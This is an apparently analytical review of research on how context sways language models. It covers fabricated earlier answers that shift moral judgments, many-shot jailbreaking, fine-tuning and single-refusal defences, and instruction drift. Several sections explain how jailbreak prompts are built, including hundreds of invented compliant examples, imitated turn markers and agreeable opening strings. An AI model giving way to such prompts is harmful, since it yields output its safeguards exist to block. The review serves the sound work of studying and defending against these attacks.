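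Some models do not change their views after acting against them. Matyas and colleagues simulated three classic experiments on attitude change, using characters run by Google's Gemma 2. In one, a character spends half an hour turning pegs on a board, finds it tedious, and is offered five dollars to tell the next participant that it was fun. When the characters relied on the model alone, their attitudes never changed. They changed only when the software led the model through a series of questions based on a theory of attitude change, such as whether any of the character's beliefs and actions conflicted. The researchers gave the characters detailed personalities and tuned the scenarios by hand, so the simulations are weak evidence about ordinary chats. Still, they are evidence against the idea that a model's opinions automatically shift toward its words whenever the two differ.

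### A fabricated earlier answer

Instead of persuading the model slowly, the baker could just tell it, "You called this forecast realistic yesterday." Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, tested such claims on eight models with 78 moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, a hospital short of beds in a pandemic must decide whether to treat a single young adult or a middle-aged parent of three first. The model answers with a digit from 1 (strongly prefer the first option) to 7 (strongly prefer the second).

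Wang and Koch first recorded each model's own preference. For seven of the models, they looked up the log-probability ℓ of each digit as the first token of the reply and converted these into probabilities that add up to one:

P(i) = exp(ℓᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ), for i and j from 1 to 7.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 does not reveal its probabilities, so they drew 20 answers and counted them. The most probable digit was the model's preference.

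They then gave the model the dilemma again, with an added line that suggested a different position. One version read "Note that your previous answer to this question was: 3." Others attributed the same answer to the user or to another AI assistant. Two more versions mentioned no earlier answer. One said that some people had suggested position 3 might be reasonable, and the other told the model to consider position 3 and evaluate it carefully.

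Wang and Koch count a model as adopting the planted position if that position becomes more probable than the model's original preference. Suppose a model gives 5 a probability of 60% and the planted position, 3, a probability of 25%. If the added line changes these to 40% and 45%, the model has adopted 3. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model adopted the planted position.

| Model | Own earlier answer | User's earlier answer | Another AI's earlier answer | Suggestion | Instruction to consider |
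|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90 | 44 | 17 | 29 | 76 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80 | 61 | 49 | 36 | 55 |
| Qwen-2.5 (7B) | 100 | 100 | 61 | 47 | 90 |
| Phi-4 | 18 | 18 | 10 | 30 | 97 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 | 11 | 8 | 7 | 85 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 20 | 14 | 10 | 9 | 53 |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 42 | 13 | 14 | 28 | 73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19 | 12 | 7 | 6 | 54 |

The planted digit is the same in every column, so only its presentation can explain the differences within a row. None of the eight models shifted most when the earlier answer was presented as the user's, as a model that simply agreed with the user would. GPT-4o adopted a position twice as often when the prompt called it the model's own, and Qwen-3.7-Max did so about three times as often. These results are better evidence that ownership matters than anything in the essay experiments.

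However, each prompt began a new conversation, so the model had never given the earlier answer and had only the user's word that it had said 3. A model that adopts the position may be trying to stay consistent with itself, or it may be trusting the user. It may also be responding to what the user seems to expect, since someone who mentions a previous answer and then repeats the question seems to want the same reply. In Armstrong's experiment, by contrast, the planted word appeared in the model's own turn.

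A model that believes it gave the earlier answer also has a fairly good reason to move some way towards it, particularly on a dilemma where it was undecided. The earlier answer is like a second opinion from a judge who shares the model's values.

The models' own preferences kept some influence. A false history had the most effect when the planted position was close to the model's own preference. In every model except Phi-4, each extra step between the two reduced the planted position's gain in probability by 4 to 12 percentage points.

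Moral dilemmas are more closely related to trained values than questions about snack foods are, but Wang and Koch chose dilemmas in which either option is defensible, so a model can change its answer from 5 to 3 without lying or helping anyone do harm. In a separate test, they gave four models arguments for wrong answers to 17 factual questions, and Qwen-3.7-Max did not move towards the wrong answers at all. They did not test the effect of planting an earlier answer to a factual question.

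### The word "your"

The effect of the line about the model's previous answer might come from the word "your" or the phrase "Note that". Wang and Koch tested the two separately on 20 of the dilemmas with four of the models. With a neutral line that mentioned only "an earlier response", GPT-4o adopted the planted position 11% of the time. Adding "your" raised this to 24%, while adding "Note that" instead raised it only to 13%. In Qwen-3.7-Max, "your" raised the rate from 10% to 36%. Neither wording had a clear effect on GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.4-mini.

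With both phrases together, GPT-4o's rate rose to 81%. Wang and Koch read this as an interaction, in which each phrase strengthens the other, but much of the increase may come from a difference in the trials. The 81% comes from 31 trials taken from the main experiment, while the other three figures come from 120 trials each. The main experiment planted only positions that the model had given a probability above 0.01% beforehand. Twenty dilemmas with six alternatives each make 120, so the new trials must have included positions that GPT-4o had given a probability of 0.01% or less. The modest increase from 11% to 24% is the cleaner estimate of the effect of "your" by itself.

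A single possessive can thus change a moral judgment in two of the four models. Wang and Koch warn that users could manipulate a model this way, since they need only make up a claim about what it said. The result doesn't show that the model's real earlier words would have at least as much influence.

### After a counterargument

Wang and Koch also tested whether the model would keep an adopted position after reading an argument against it. For every planted position, they wrote a second prompt that argued for the model's original preference, then counted how many of the adopted positions the model still favoured.

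In seven of the eight models, a sentence or two of counterargument undid most of the changes. Between 26% and 31% of the changes survived in GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini, Qwen-3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V3.2, compared with 42% in Phi-4, 47% in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 86% in Qwen-2.5. Multiplying the rates from the two stages roughly estimates the total effect. A fabricated earlier answer survived the counterargument in about 23% of GPT-4o's trials (26% of 90%) and 3% of GPT-5.4's (27% of 12%).

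According to Wang and Koch, a model that still favours the planted position defends it "simply because it committed to it a round earlier". Their procedure cannot show this. The second prompt started a new conversation that restated the dilemma, repeated the line about the previous answer, and then gave the counterargument. It did not include the model's first reply, in which it had adopted and justified the position. The model therefore had no record of committing to anything, and the repeated line could have shifted its answer again, as it had the first time.

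The result also depends on which trials they counted. A model adopts a planted position most easily when it was nearly undecided, and on those dilemmas there is little reason to favour its original preference, even with an argument for it. A proper test of persistence would have to keep the model's own reply and justification in the conversation, remove the repeated line, and compare the result with a conversation in which the model never adopted the position.

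Once a model had adopted a position, the way the prompt had introduced it made no detectable difference to whether the model kept it. GPT-4o kept between 23% and 32% of positions whether the prompt had presented them as its own answer, an instruction or a suggestion. This counts against the idea that models kept positions because they were committed to them as their own, since positions presented as the model's own answer should then have lasted longest.

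### Why the newer models move less

Wang and Koch treat GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-2.5 as the older models and the other five as newer. The older models adopted a fabricated earlier answer in 80% to 100% of trials, and the newer ones in 12% to 42%. All eight began as models trained to predict text, so a fixed tendency from pretraining to adopt such answers should appear in both groups. Since the newer models did so much less often, either something in them counteracts the tendency or it was never fixed.

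The division by age is imprecise. DeepSeek-V3.2 came out in late 2025, about a year after Phi-4, and Wang and Koch group Phi-4 with the older models in another experiment. Comparisons between models from the same company are more informative. OpenAI's rate fell from 90% in GPT-4o to 12% in GPT-5.4, and Alibaba's fell from 100% in Qwen-2.5 to 42% in Qwen-3.7-Max, although the Qwen-2.5 model tested was small and Qwen-3.7-Max is large.

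In the OpenAI comparison, GPT-4o seems to have faced an easier set of planted positions than GPT-5.4. Judging by the trial counts, Wang and Koch tested GPT-4o on only 145 positions in each condition, after discarding those it had considered hopeless, but tested GPT-5.4 on all 468. If GPT-4o had rejected all 323 missing positions, the most extreme case, its rate would have been 28% instead of 90%. That is still more than double GPT-5.4's rate, so the rate probably did fall between the two models, but the drop could be much smaller than in the headline figures.

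Wang and Koch connect the fall with developers' efforts to reduce sycophancy. They propose testing this directly by fine-tuning a model against sycophancy and seeing whether the word "your" loses its influence. If they are right, post-training can greatly weaken the effect, and it would be misleading to say that trained values merely hold it back until the conversation grows long enough. But their experiment included no base models, so it can't show how strong the effect was before post-training. It also included no long conversations, in which a weakened effect might have built up again.

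Newer models may also be better at detecting that a user's claim about their previous answer is unsupported, since the context contains no such answer. If so, the rates are falling because the models rely less on what users say about the past, and the same models could still be strongly influenced by words that do appear in their own turns.

The last column of the table suggests that the newer models can still be swayed. A bare instruction to consider a position and evaluate it carefully led them to adopt it in 53% to 97% of trials, far more often than a claim about their own earlier answer did. In the three older models, the claim about an earlier answer had the larger effect. The instruction doesn't ask a model to accept the position, so the newer models seem to have replaced one weakness with another that is closer to sycophancy.

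In another experiment, Wang and Koch tested whether models kept an answer they had actually given. Each model stated its judgment, read arguments from three other copies of itself, and then judged again, with its first statement included in the transcript and labelled as its own. When all three copies disagreed with the original answer, its probability fell below one half in 92% of trials for Phi-4 and Qwen-2.5, and in 42% for five stronger models.

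The opposition experiment had no version in which the model faced the same opposition without seeing its first statement, so either a stable preference or pressure to be self-consistent could explain the resistance. If a single pull towards "my earlier answer" lay behind both experiments, the models that most readily adopted a fabricated answer should also have held on most firmly to a real one. Instead, Qwen-2.5 adopted every fabricated answer but abandoned its real one in 93% of trials against unanimous opposition, while GPT-5.4-mini adopted only a fifth of the fabricated answers and abandoned its real one in 14%.

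## Hundreds of examples in one prompt

The planted answers and essays described so far came one at a time. If the pressure to match earlier replies grows with their number, it should be much clearer in a context that holds hundreds of them. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) filled prompts with invented exchanges in which a user asks for something harmful and an assistant helps. They then added a new harmful question and measured whether the model would help with that too. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give replies its developer trained it to withhold, and a "shot" is one example exchange. Prompts with hundreds of shots became possible in 2023, when the longest contexts grew from about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay, to the length of several novels.

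Developers now know the attack well, and some train against it. It is still useful as a measurement because it sets the context directly against a trained value. Post-training taught the model to refuse, every example in the prompt shows an assistant complying, and the experimenter controls the exact number of examples.

### The power law

Anil and colleagues tested Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. Five examples did not get Claude 2.0 to produce violent or deceitful material, but 256 did so consistently. The rate of harmful replies was still rising in the longest prompts, of nearly 70,000 tokens. On yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy, around 128 examples were enough to make all five models answer as the examples did.

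A success rate is a coarse measure, since a rise from one in a million to one in a thousand looks like no change at all. The researchers therefore also recorded the probability that a model gave to a particular harmful answer, and found that it followed a power law:

−E[log P(harmful answer | n examples)] = C n^(−α) + K.

P is the probability of the harmful answer after n examples, and E is an average over many questions and many sets of examples. The minus sign makes the left side positive, so a smaller value means the harmful answer is more likely. C sets the curve's starting height, α sets how quickly it falls as n grows, and K is a floor that remains however large n gets. If K is zero and both axes are logarithmic, the curve is a straight line, where C sets the intercept and α sets the slope.

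With invented values of C = 8, α = 0.5 and K = 0 for a yes-or-no question, the left side is 8 after one example, which corresponds to a probability of e^(−8), or 0.03%. It falls to 2 (14%) after 16 examples, 1 (37%) after 64 and 0.5 (61%) after 256. If post-training doubled C and left α unchanged, the model would need four times as many examples to reach each probability. If post-training reduced α to zero, extra examples would make no difference.

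It therefore matters a lot which of the two numbers training changes. Anil and colleagues measured the curve during ordinary post-training, which included fine-tuning on good replies and reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for better replies. Both methods raised the starting height without reducing the slope, α. The researchers then trained on the attack itself, using prompts with up to ten harmful examples and either demonstrating or rewarding a harmless final reply. The starting height rose again, and the slope stayed about the same.

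This is the best support so far for the idea that context increasingly overrides trained values. Models refused when the prompt contained few examples and complied when it contained enough. But the same kind of curve appeared when the researchers gave models examples of trivia and commonsense questions, which don't conflict with training. The researchers suggest that many-shot jailbreaking works through the same mechanisms as in-context learning. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family also had a larger α, apparently because they learn better from examples of any kind. If the mechanisms are the same, developers would have to remove the effect without damaging in-context learning, which users rely on.

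### Examples as evidence about a character

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) gives a Bayesian explanation of why examples change a model's reply to a question it refuses when asked alone. On this account, the examples are evidence about which character is speaking, and compliant answers to harmful questions are more likely to come from a character who complies. This is close to the role-play view.

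A toy calculation shows how this could produce a sudden change. Suppose the odds are 10,000 to 1 in favour of a refusing character before the model reads any examples, and that each example is twice as likely under a complying character. By Bayes' rule, each example doubles the odds of the complying character, so that after n examples

odds of complying = 2ⁿ / 10,000.

After five examples, the probability of the complying character is only 0.3%, and after ten it is 9%. After thirteen, the odds are 8,192 to 10,000, a probability of 45%. The fourteenth example doubles the odds to 16,384 to 10,000, which raises the probability to 62%, and after twenty examples it is 99%. A tester who stopped at five examples would have reported a safe model, although the fifth example also doubled the odds.

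Training that raised the initial odds of refusing a hundredfold, to a million to one, would delay the flip by only six examples, from the fourteenth to the twentieth. This is the Bayesian counterpart of changing the starting height without changing the slope.

### Why real curves are slower

Real models can need hundreds of examples. In the toy case, −log P falls by about 0.69 with each example until the flip, then halves with each further one. In real models it follows a power law, which falls much more slowly. Each example in the toy case counts as new evidence, but real examples resemble one another, so the hundredth adds little to the first ninety-nine.

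Bigelow and colleagues allow for this with a discount on later examples. Their formula for the log-odds of the complying character is

log-odds = b + γ N^(1−α),

where N is the number of examples, b is the log-odds before the first one, γ is the strength of the evidence, and α, between 0 and 1, is the discount. With α = 0, the formula gives the toy case. With α = 0.5 and the same starting odds and strength of evidence, the flip comes at the 177th example instead of the fourteenth, and odds of a million to one would delay it to the 398th. The discount does not follow from Bayes' rule. The researchers added it because earlier work, including the study by Anil and colleagues, had found power laws in the data.

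To test the formula, they asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it would make various statements, after showing it up to 128 examples of someone answering as a psychopath, a narcissist or one of three other characters. They also changed the starting odds directly by shifting the model's internal state towards or away from the character, much as Armstrong shifted it towards "Yes". In the formula, this steering adds a constant to b. The model flipped after fewer examples when steered towards the character, and after more when steered away. For steering strengths left out of the fitting, the correlation between predicted and real values was 0.98 for the probabilities and 0.97 for the number of examples at which the model flipped.

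If the formula is right, a trained disposition and the evidence in the context add up on one scale. Neither has absolute priority, and a stronger disposition takes more evidence to overcome. However, the researchers fitted four free parameters to behaviour averaged over many prompts. The fit was good only for moderate steering, and very strong steering made the answers random. Saying "yes" to an unpleasant statement is also a milder failure than helping with a crime.

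Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, compared the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a Bayesian formula with separate terms for how likely a behaviour is at the start and how well the model knows it. Harmful behaviour was less likely at the start in the post-trained version, but enough examples still produced it. Arora and colleagues conclude that post-training changed how likely the behaviour was but not the model's underlying knowledge of it, which agrees with what Anil and colleagues found in Claude.

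The models behave roughly as if they were weighing evidence about characters, but Arora and colleagues caution that other mechanisms could produce the same curves. Three formulas not based on Bayes' rule fitted the curves of seven post-trained models about as well as the Bayesian one, with average errors between 0.160 and 0.168 for all four. When the researchers trained small models from scratch, heavier fine-tuning did alter the models' knowledge of the unwanted behaviour. They suspect that commercial post-training may be too small, compared with pretraining, to do the same.

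### Training that flattened the slope

*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) soon contradicted the claim that fine-tuning can't change the slope. Panickssery had also worked on the original study. Ackerman and Panickssery first reproduced the power law in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then fine-tuned the model on about 4,000 examples. Some were attack prompts that ended in a proper refusal or a polite answer, and others were ordinary conversations.

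A company that hosts a model can strip the markers that label user and assistant turns from anything a user types, so an attacker has to improvise imitations. Ackerman and Panickssery tested prompts with the real markers and prompts with imitations. The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified the model's final reply as inappropriate after the longest prompts tested (48 examples for most sets).

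| Examples in the prompt | Original model, real markers | Original model, imitation markers | Fine-tuned model, real markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, set 1 | 44% | 1% | 2% |
| Harmful questions, set 2 | 29% | 0% | 1% |
| Harmful questions, set 3 | 21% | 0% | 4% |
| Insults to the user | 96% | 73% | 0% |

Fine-tuning greatly flattened the slope and in some sets removed it. The fine-tuned model could still learn an unfamiliar task from examples, and it refused fewer harmless requests than before. Its replies in ordinary conversation were somewhat worse. Two AI judges preferred the original model's replies in 53% of comparisons and the fine-tuned model's in about 20%.

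Ackerman and Panickssery think they succeeded where Anil and colleagues failed because their training data included prompts with imitation markers. The length of the training prompts may also matter. Anil and colleagues trained on at most ten examples and tested on up to thirty, so the model had to refuse in longer prompts than it had seen in training. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 65 examples and tested on no more than 48. They project that jailbreaks on one set of harmful questions would start to reappear at around 256 examples, about four times what fits in this model's context. Their result shows that training can counter the influence of examples over the tested range, not just shift the starting point, but it doesn't show that training removes that influence entirely.

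### One refusal in the right place

In the toy case, evidence adds up regardless of order, and one refusal would cancel about one compliant example. But in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that the effect of one refusal depended heavily on its position. They added a single exchange, a harmful request followed by a refusal, to prompts containing 32 harmful examples. With Llama-3.1-8B and requests from HarmBench, a public test collection, the attack succeeded 63.5% of the time without the refusal. The rate fell to 58% with the refusal at the start of the prompt, 42.5% with it among the harmful examples, and 4.2% with it at the end, after the question the attacker wanted answered.

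The position test helps to explain why a set of refusals had little effect in an earlier study by Anil and colleagues. Placed before a 205-example prompt, the refusals lowered the success rate only from 61% to 54%, while a plain warning before and after the prompt lowered it to 2%. In both studies, text near the end had the most effect.

Llama scored 77.8% on a set of school mathematics problems with the late refusal added and 78.1% without it. This suggests that the refusal does not merely distract the model into treating the attacker's question as already dealt with. If it did, the model should also stop answering ordinary questions that come before the refusal.

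Chen and colleagues explain many-shot jailbreaking as a kind of temporary fine-tuning. Each harmful example moves the model's internal state a small step, as training on that example would, and a refusal placed after the question moves it back. When they increased the number of examples from one to sixteen, they observed the internal state at the end of a fixed harmful question move steadily from the region typical of harmful requests to the region typical of harmless ones. But their account of the refusal cannot be right as stated. Models of this type compute each token from the tokens before it, so a later refusal can't change how the model has already represented the question and must affect the reply in some other way.

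Some of the paper's figures also need caution, because it reports Qwen2.5-7B's success rate at 32 examples as 39.5% in the main results and 22% in a later test. But the gap between the start and the end of the prompt is too large for such a discrepancy to explain. That gap complicates the general claim, because if one recent refusal can outweigh 32 compliant replies, the size of the record matters less than what the model read last.

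### Which examples transfer

In a long, friendly conversation, the assistant gives many helpful replies, nearly all of them harmless. Do these also wear down its refusals? In *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, Dai and Patel (2026) wrote prompts that mixed examples of an assistant answering harmless requests with examples of it answering harmful ones. They then asked four open models 1,404 harmful questions, twice each.

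The two kinds of example were not interchangeable, so the models had learned more than that "the assistant says yes". With the total number of examples fixed, Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Gemma-4-31B generally complied more often as the share of harmful examples rose. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, rarely complied whatever the mixture. Dai and Patel suspect that OpenAI had trained it to resist many-shot prompts.

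To isolate the harmless examples, they fixed the number of harmful ones, varied the number of harmless ones, and fitted the equation

log-odds of complying = β₀ + β₁ log(N_h + 1) + β₂ log(N_b + 1),

where N_h and N_b are the numbers of harmful and harmless examples. A positive β₂ means that harmless help makes harmful help more likely. It was −0.20 for Gemma, −0.18 for Llama, −0.01 for OLMo (too small to distinguish from zero) and +0.03 for GPT-OSS. With natural logarithms, 31 harmless examples would cut Gemma's odds of complying in half, since 32^(−0.20) is about 0.5. The harmful examples stayed in their place directly before the question, so the harmless ones had not pushed them further away.

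The Bayesian account easily explains most of these results. A well-behaved assistant also answers harmless questions, so a harmless answer is little evidence of whether the speaker would refuse a harmful question. That fits the OLMo results. For Gemma and Llama, ordinary helpfulness apparently counted as evidence of a well-behaved character, which is how Dai and Patel interpret the results. These findings suggest that the baker's twenty messages about ovens and menus would not by themselves make a model more likely to mislead a bank, and could even make it less likely to do so.

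Whether harmless examples make a model more likely to comply with harmful requests seems to depend on its training. Dai and Patel tested three of the OLMo versions that its developers released from different stages of post-training. In the version fine-tuned only on example replies, harmless examples raised compliance with harmful requests (β₂ = +0.09). This effect disappeared after the next stage, in which the model learned from pairs of better and worse replies, and it did not return in the final version. Later training therefore removed a general momentum towards saying yes but left the influence of harmful examples in place. Dai and Patel did not test the base model, so it's unclear whether that momentum came from pretraining.

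Order also mattered, which it would not if the models were simply tallying evidence. With 32 examples of each kind, the three susceptible models complied most often when the harmful examples came last and least often when they came first or in the middle. The difference between the highest and lowest compliance rates was 35 percentage points for Gemma, 19 for Llama and 13 for OLMo.

Examples also transfer better to new topics when they are varied. Anil and colleagues showed Claude 2.0 different sets of examples before asking it questions about deception. Examples about discrimination alone had no effect, but a mixture of every topic except deception worked about as well as examples about deception itself. Seeing an assistant comply with one kind of request is weak evidence that it will comply with other kinds, while a broad mixture suggests that it will comply with anything.

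Dai and Patel's last experiment bears on consistency within a single reply. They began every example answer with a fixed phrase, such as "Sure I can help with that!", and checked whether the models copied it. When Llama refused, it still opened with that phrase about half the time. The strings that force a model to begin "Sure, here's" rely on an agreeable opening leading to an agreeable reply, but Llama often refused after such an opening. Gemma almost never used the phrase when it refused, so the two models seem to combine imitation and refusal in different ways.

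### How newer models fare

Resistance varies widely among recent commercial models. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) tested prompts with 256 examples. They never succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but succeeded 44% of the time against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 68.5% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models.

In these results, better models were not consistently safer or more vulnerable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave way far more often than the small and much older Qwen2.5-7B, at 28%, as one might expect if strong in-context learning makes a model more vulnerable. But GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is also a strong model, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.5, two capable open models from China, gave way only 2.5% of the time. Evidently, something developers do after pretraining can keep any vulnerability from pretraining from showing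 at this length. In a commercial service, this may be a separate filter that screens prompts or replies, and we cannot tell from a success rate whether a filter or a change in the model is responsible.

Small differences in method also affect the rates. No 256-example prompt succeeded against GPT-4o in these tests, but Chen and colleagues found that about 10% of much shorter prompts did. The two teams used different examples and different automatic judges.

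### Whose examples are they?

The model wrote none of these examples. In Anil and colleagues' experiments, they came from a different model trained to follow instructions but not to refuse. Like a model's own earlier replies, though, they appear in the prompt as the assistant's turns. Many-shot jailbreaking is close to self-consistency pressure if the examples influence the model because of that placement, but it is pattern imitation if they would work as well when attributed to any other speaker.

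Using the set of examples in which the assistant insults the user, Anil and colleagues swapped the "user" and "assistant" labels throughout, translated them into another language, or replaced them with "Question" and "Answer". These changes altered the starting height of the curve but not its slope, and the altered prompts were, if anything, more effective. The researchers suggest that post-training had not prepared the model for such formats. They also found that the model's internal representations of the unfamiliar labels grew more like those of the real ones as examples accumulated, as if the model were inferring from the text which speaker was the assistant.

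So the word "assistant" is not essential. But changing the speaker's name throughout the dialogue seems to leave the same speaker answering in every example, so the model could still be keeping that speaker consistent.

Ackerman and Panickssery's imitation markers come closer to a change of role. Real markers make the examples look like the assistant's own earlier turns, while imitation markers leave the whole invented dialogue inside a single user message, which the model then answers in a real assistant turn. Switching to imitation markers reduced inappropriate replies from 21–44% to 1% or less on the three sets of harmful questions. On the insults, the rate fell only from 96% to 73%, and the slope stayed the same.

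The two studies agree on insults, the only kind of material where both changed the labels. Their apparent disagreement about the slope concerns harmful questions, where an example's role may matter much more. That would make sense if a model picks up a rude tone from any nearby text, while its readiness to help with crimes depends on who showed that readiness in the examples. Ackerman and Panickssery suggest more simply that an 8-billion-parameter model may have failed to recognise the improvised markers as a dialogue. A larger model might recognise them and follow the examples again. Separating the two explanations would require an authorship test that puts the same words under markers the model knows well, once in its own turns and once in someone else's.

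They also intervened inside the model, using a vector they had earlier connected with a model's recognition of its own writing. They hoped to make the model register the planted replies as the user's text instead of its own. No version worked. Weak interventions had no effect on the jailbreaks, and strong ones also disrupted the model's handling of ordinary prompts. The failure is little evidence either way, because the vector may not have represented authorship in this setting.

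Many-shot prompts also lack most of what a model could be consistent with in a real conversation. The researchers put unrelated questions in random order, so no position or story carries over from one to the next, only the assistant's readiness to comply. A model's own replies might have a stronger influence, because they match its style and connect with one another, or a weaker one, because a well-trained model rarely produces a long run of harmful answers. An agent on a long task could build up such a run without any attacker, because its context fills up with its own earlier actions.

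## Characters that fade and characters that give way

In ordinary use, a model told to play a character soon writes its own examples of that character, without anyone planting them in the context. After twenty replies as a pirate, the context contains twenty samples of pirate talk in the model's own turns. If the pressure to match those turns grows with their number, the character should become harder to change as the conversation continues. In several experiments, the assigned character or value faded instead.

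Researchers use the term persona drift for a model's gradual move away from the character that training or a prompt gave it. The term covers both the loss of a character assigned in the conversation and the loss of the model's default character, the Assistant. The claim that a model's earlier words override its trained values as they accumulate predicts the loss of the Assistant, but it does not predict that an assigned character will fade while the conversation is full of replies in that character.

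### Two chatbots in conversation

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, had two copies of the same chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds, each with its own system prompt. One copy might be told to always reply in French and the other to respond with lots of joy. To check whether the first chatbot was still following its instruction in round five, for example, the researchers took the transcript up to that point and replaced the other chatbot's latest message with a fixed question, such as what to do in London as a tourist. A short program estimated the probability that the answer was in French. The test questions never became part of the conversation.

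*Measuring and Controlling Persona Drift in Language Model Dialogs* tested models on 100 instructions written for the study, covering languages, answer formats, characters, facts to remember and multiple-choice replies. In 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its instruction less and less as the conversation went on, and GPT-3.5 drifted too. The paper's first version, which has this title, called this persona drift. The later version calls it instruction drift, which fits better because some of the instructions, such as replying in French, don't describe a persona.

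Both models date from 2023, so the size of their drift is weak evidence about current models. Still, self-consistency pressure does not easily explain the pattern. The chatbot's early replies followed the instruction, so the context soon contained its own examples of the right behaviour. Pressure to match those examples should have kept it using French even if the instruction had lost its influence. The same pressure could have sped up the drift once a few replies had broken the instruction, but it is unlikely to have started the drift.

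The chatbot also gradually adopted the other chatbot's instruction. After several rounds with a joyful partner, a model with no instruction to be joyful scored higher on joy. This looks like the general tendency to continue a pattern, whoever produced it. The drift also appeared when the other chatbot had no instruction, so it did not depend on a rival one.

### Attention decay

Li and colleagues suspected that the model was giving its instruction too little attention, in a technical sense of the word. When a model computes the next token, components called attention heads draw on all the earlier tokens. Each head divides its attention among them in shares that add up to one. If α(t, i) is the share that token i receives when the model computes token t, the system prompt's total share is

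π(t) = Σ α(t, i), summed over the tokens of the system prompt.

Li and colleagues tracked one attention head of the smaller LLaMA2-7B over twelve conversations. The prompt's share of attention stayed almost constant while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply between one turn and the next. The conversation's growing length alone would not produce these sharp drops. If every token received an equal share, a 50-token prompt's share would fall smoothly, from 10% after 500 tokens to 2.5% after 2,000.

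Their explanation is geometric. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, which we can picture as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions. The arrows for the system prompt's tokens point in roughly similar directions, so they lie within a narrow cone. Attention combines earlier arrows into weighted averages, and an average of arrows inside a cone stays inside it. So as long as the model adds only its own tokens, the new arrows stay close to the prompt's. The arrows for the user's words can point in any direction, so each user message widens the cone and makes the prompt a smaller part of it.

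Li and colleagues prove the part about the model's own words for a simplified network, on the assumption that the network's internal transformations keep arrows within the cone. For the user's words, they prove that enough random tokens will almost certainly widen the cone to the whole space. With D dimensions and a permitted failure probability η, it is enough to have

n ≥ 4D + 2 log(1/η)

tokens. LLaMA2-chat-70B has 8,192 dimensions, so the guarantee begins at more than 32,000 user tokens, eight times what fits in that model's context. Real messages are not random either, as the researchers acknowledge. The theory is more of a sketch than an account of what happened within eight rounds.

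If the sketch is right, though, the user's words weaken the early instruction and the model's own words do almost no harm, which reverses their roles in the general claim.

Split-softmax, a remedy based on this idea, raises the prompt's share from π to π^k, for some k between 0 and 1, and shrinks the other shares so that the total is still one. With k = 0.5, a share of 4% becomes 20%, because the square root of 0.04 is 0.2, and the share for the rest of the conversation falls from 96% to 80%. This kept LLaMA2-chat-70B closer to its instructions, but stronger settings lowered its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. Repeating the system prompt before the user's messages involved a similar trade-off and also used up context. It worked better than split-softmax late in the conversation but worse early on.

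The remedy's success is only weak evidence that attention decay causes the drift, because emphasising an instruction would probably make a model follow it more closely whatever the cause.

### A value that wore off

*VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent test, which ran for 100 turns. At the first turn, the researchers told Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-32B to answer as a person who strongly values, or strongly rejects, the welfare of the people close to them. The models then answered 100 questions from a values questionnaire without another reminder. Another model scored each answer from −10 (strongly opposed to the value) to +10 (strongly in favour) by ranking it among reference texts of known strength. The researchers ran each version 50 times, with the questions in a new random order each time, so that later questions were on average as relevant as earlier ones.

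Both the kind and the unkind character faded towards neutral. The kind one faded even though post-training favours kindness, so the opening instruction seems to have lost influence. The unkind character faded slightly faster, possibly because post-training was also pulling the model back towards kindness.

By turn 50 the model had written dozens of answers in character, and yet the character was weaker than at the start. This counts against a pressure that grows with the record. It does not show that the earlier answers had no influence. Suppose the distance of each answer from some resting level d is a fixed fraction r of the previous answer's distance. If mₜ is the strength of the value in answer t, then

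mₜ − d = r (mₜ₋₁ − d).

If r is above 1, the character grows more exaggerated with each answer, and if r is 1, it stays the same. If r were 0.98, a made-up value, each answer would nearly copy the one before, but only 13% (0.98¹⁰⁰) of the original distance would remain after 100 steps. So self-consistency pressure could be strong from one answer to the next and the character could still fade over a long conversation.

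This may also explain why hundreds of planted examples could override training, while the models' own answers could not preserve an assigned value. The last example in a many-shot prompt is as extreme as the first, but each of a model's own answers can be a little milder than the one before, and so weaker evidence for the character.

The test covered one value and two models, and both versions began with an injected character. Without a run that began with no instruction, we can't tell whether these models would have ended up neutral anyway.

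### When the model and the user pull apart

In Kim's test, nobody argued with the model. In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) added a second model that played a user with its own values. They used two pairs of opposing values from Shalom Schwartz's psychological theory: universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) against power, and self-direction against security. They steered Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B towards one value in a pair, while the simulated user pushed towards the same value or its rival for ten turns.

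To measure the result, they trained a linear probe, a simple formula that estimates from a model's internal state which values a text expresses. The score after each reply is

Aₜ = zₐ − z_b,

where zₐ and z_b are the standardised probe scores for the value that the model favours by default and for its rival. All three models leaned towards universalism and self-direction without any steering, though the lean towards universalism was slight in two of them.

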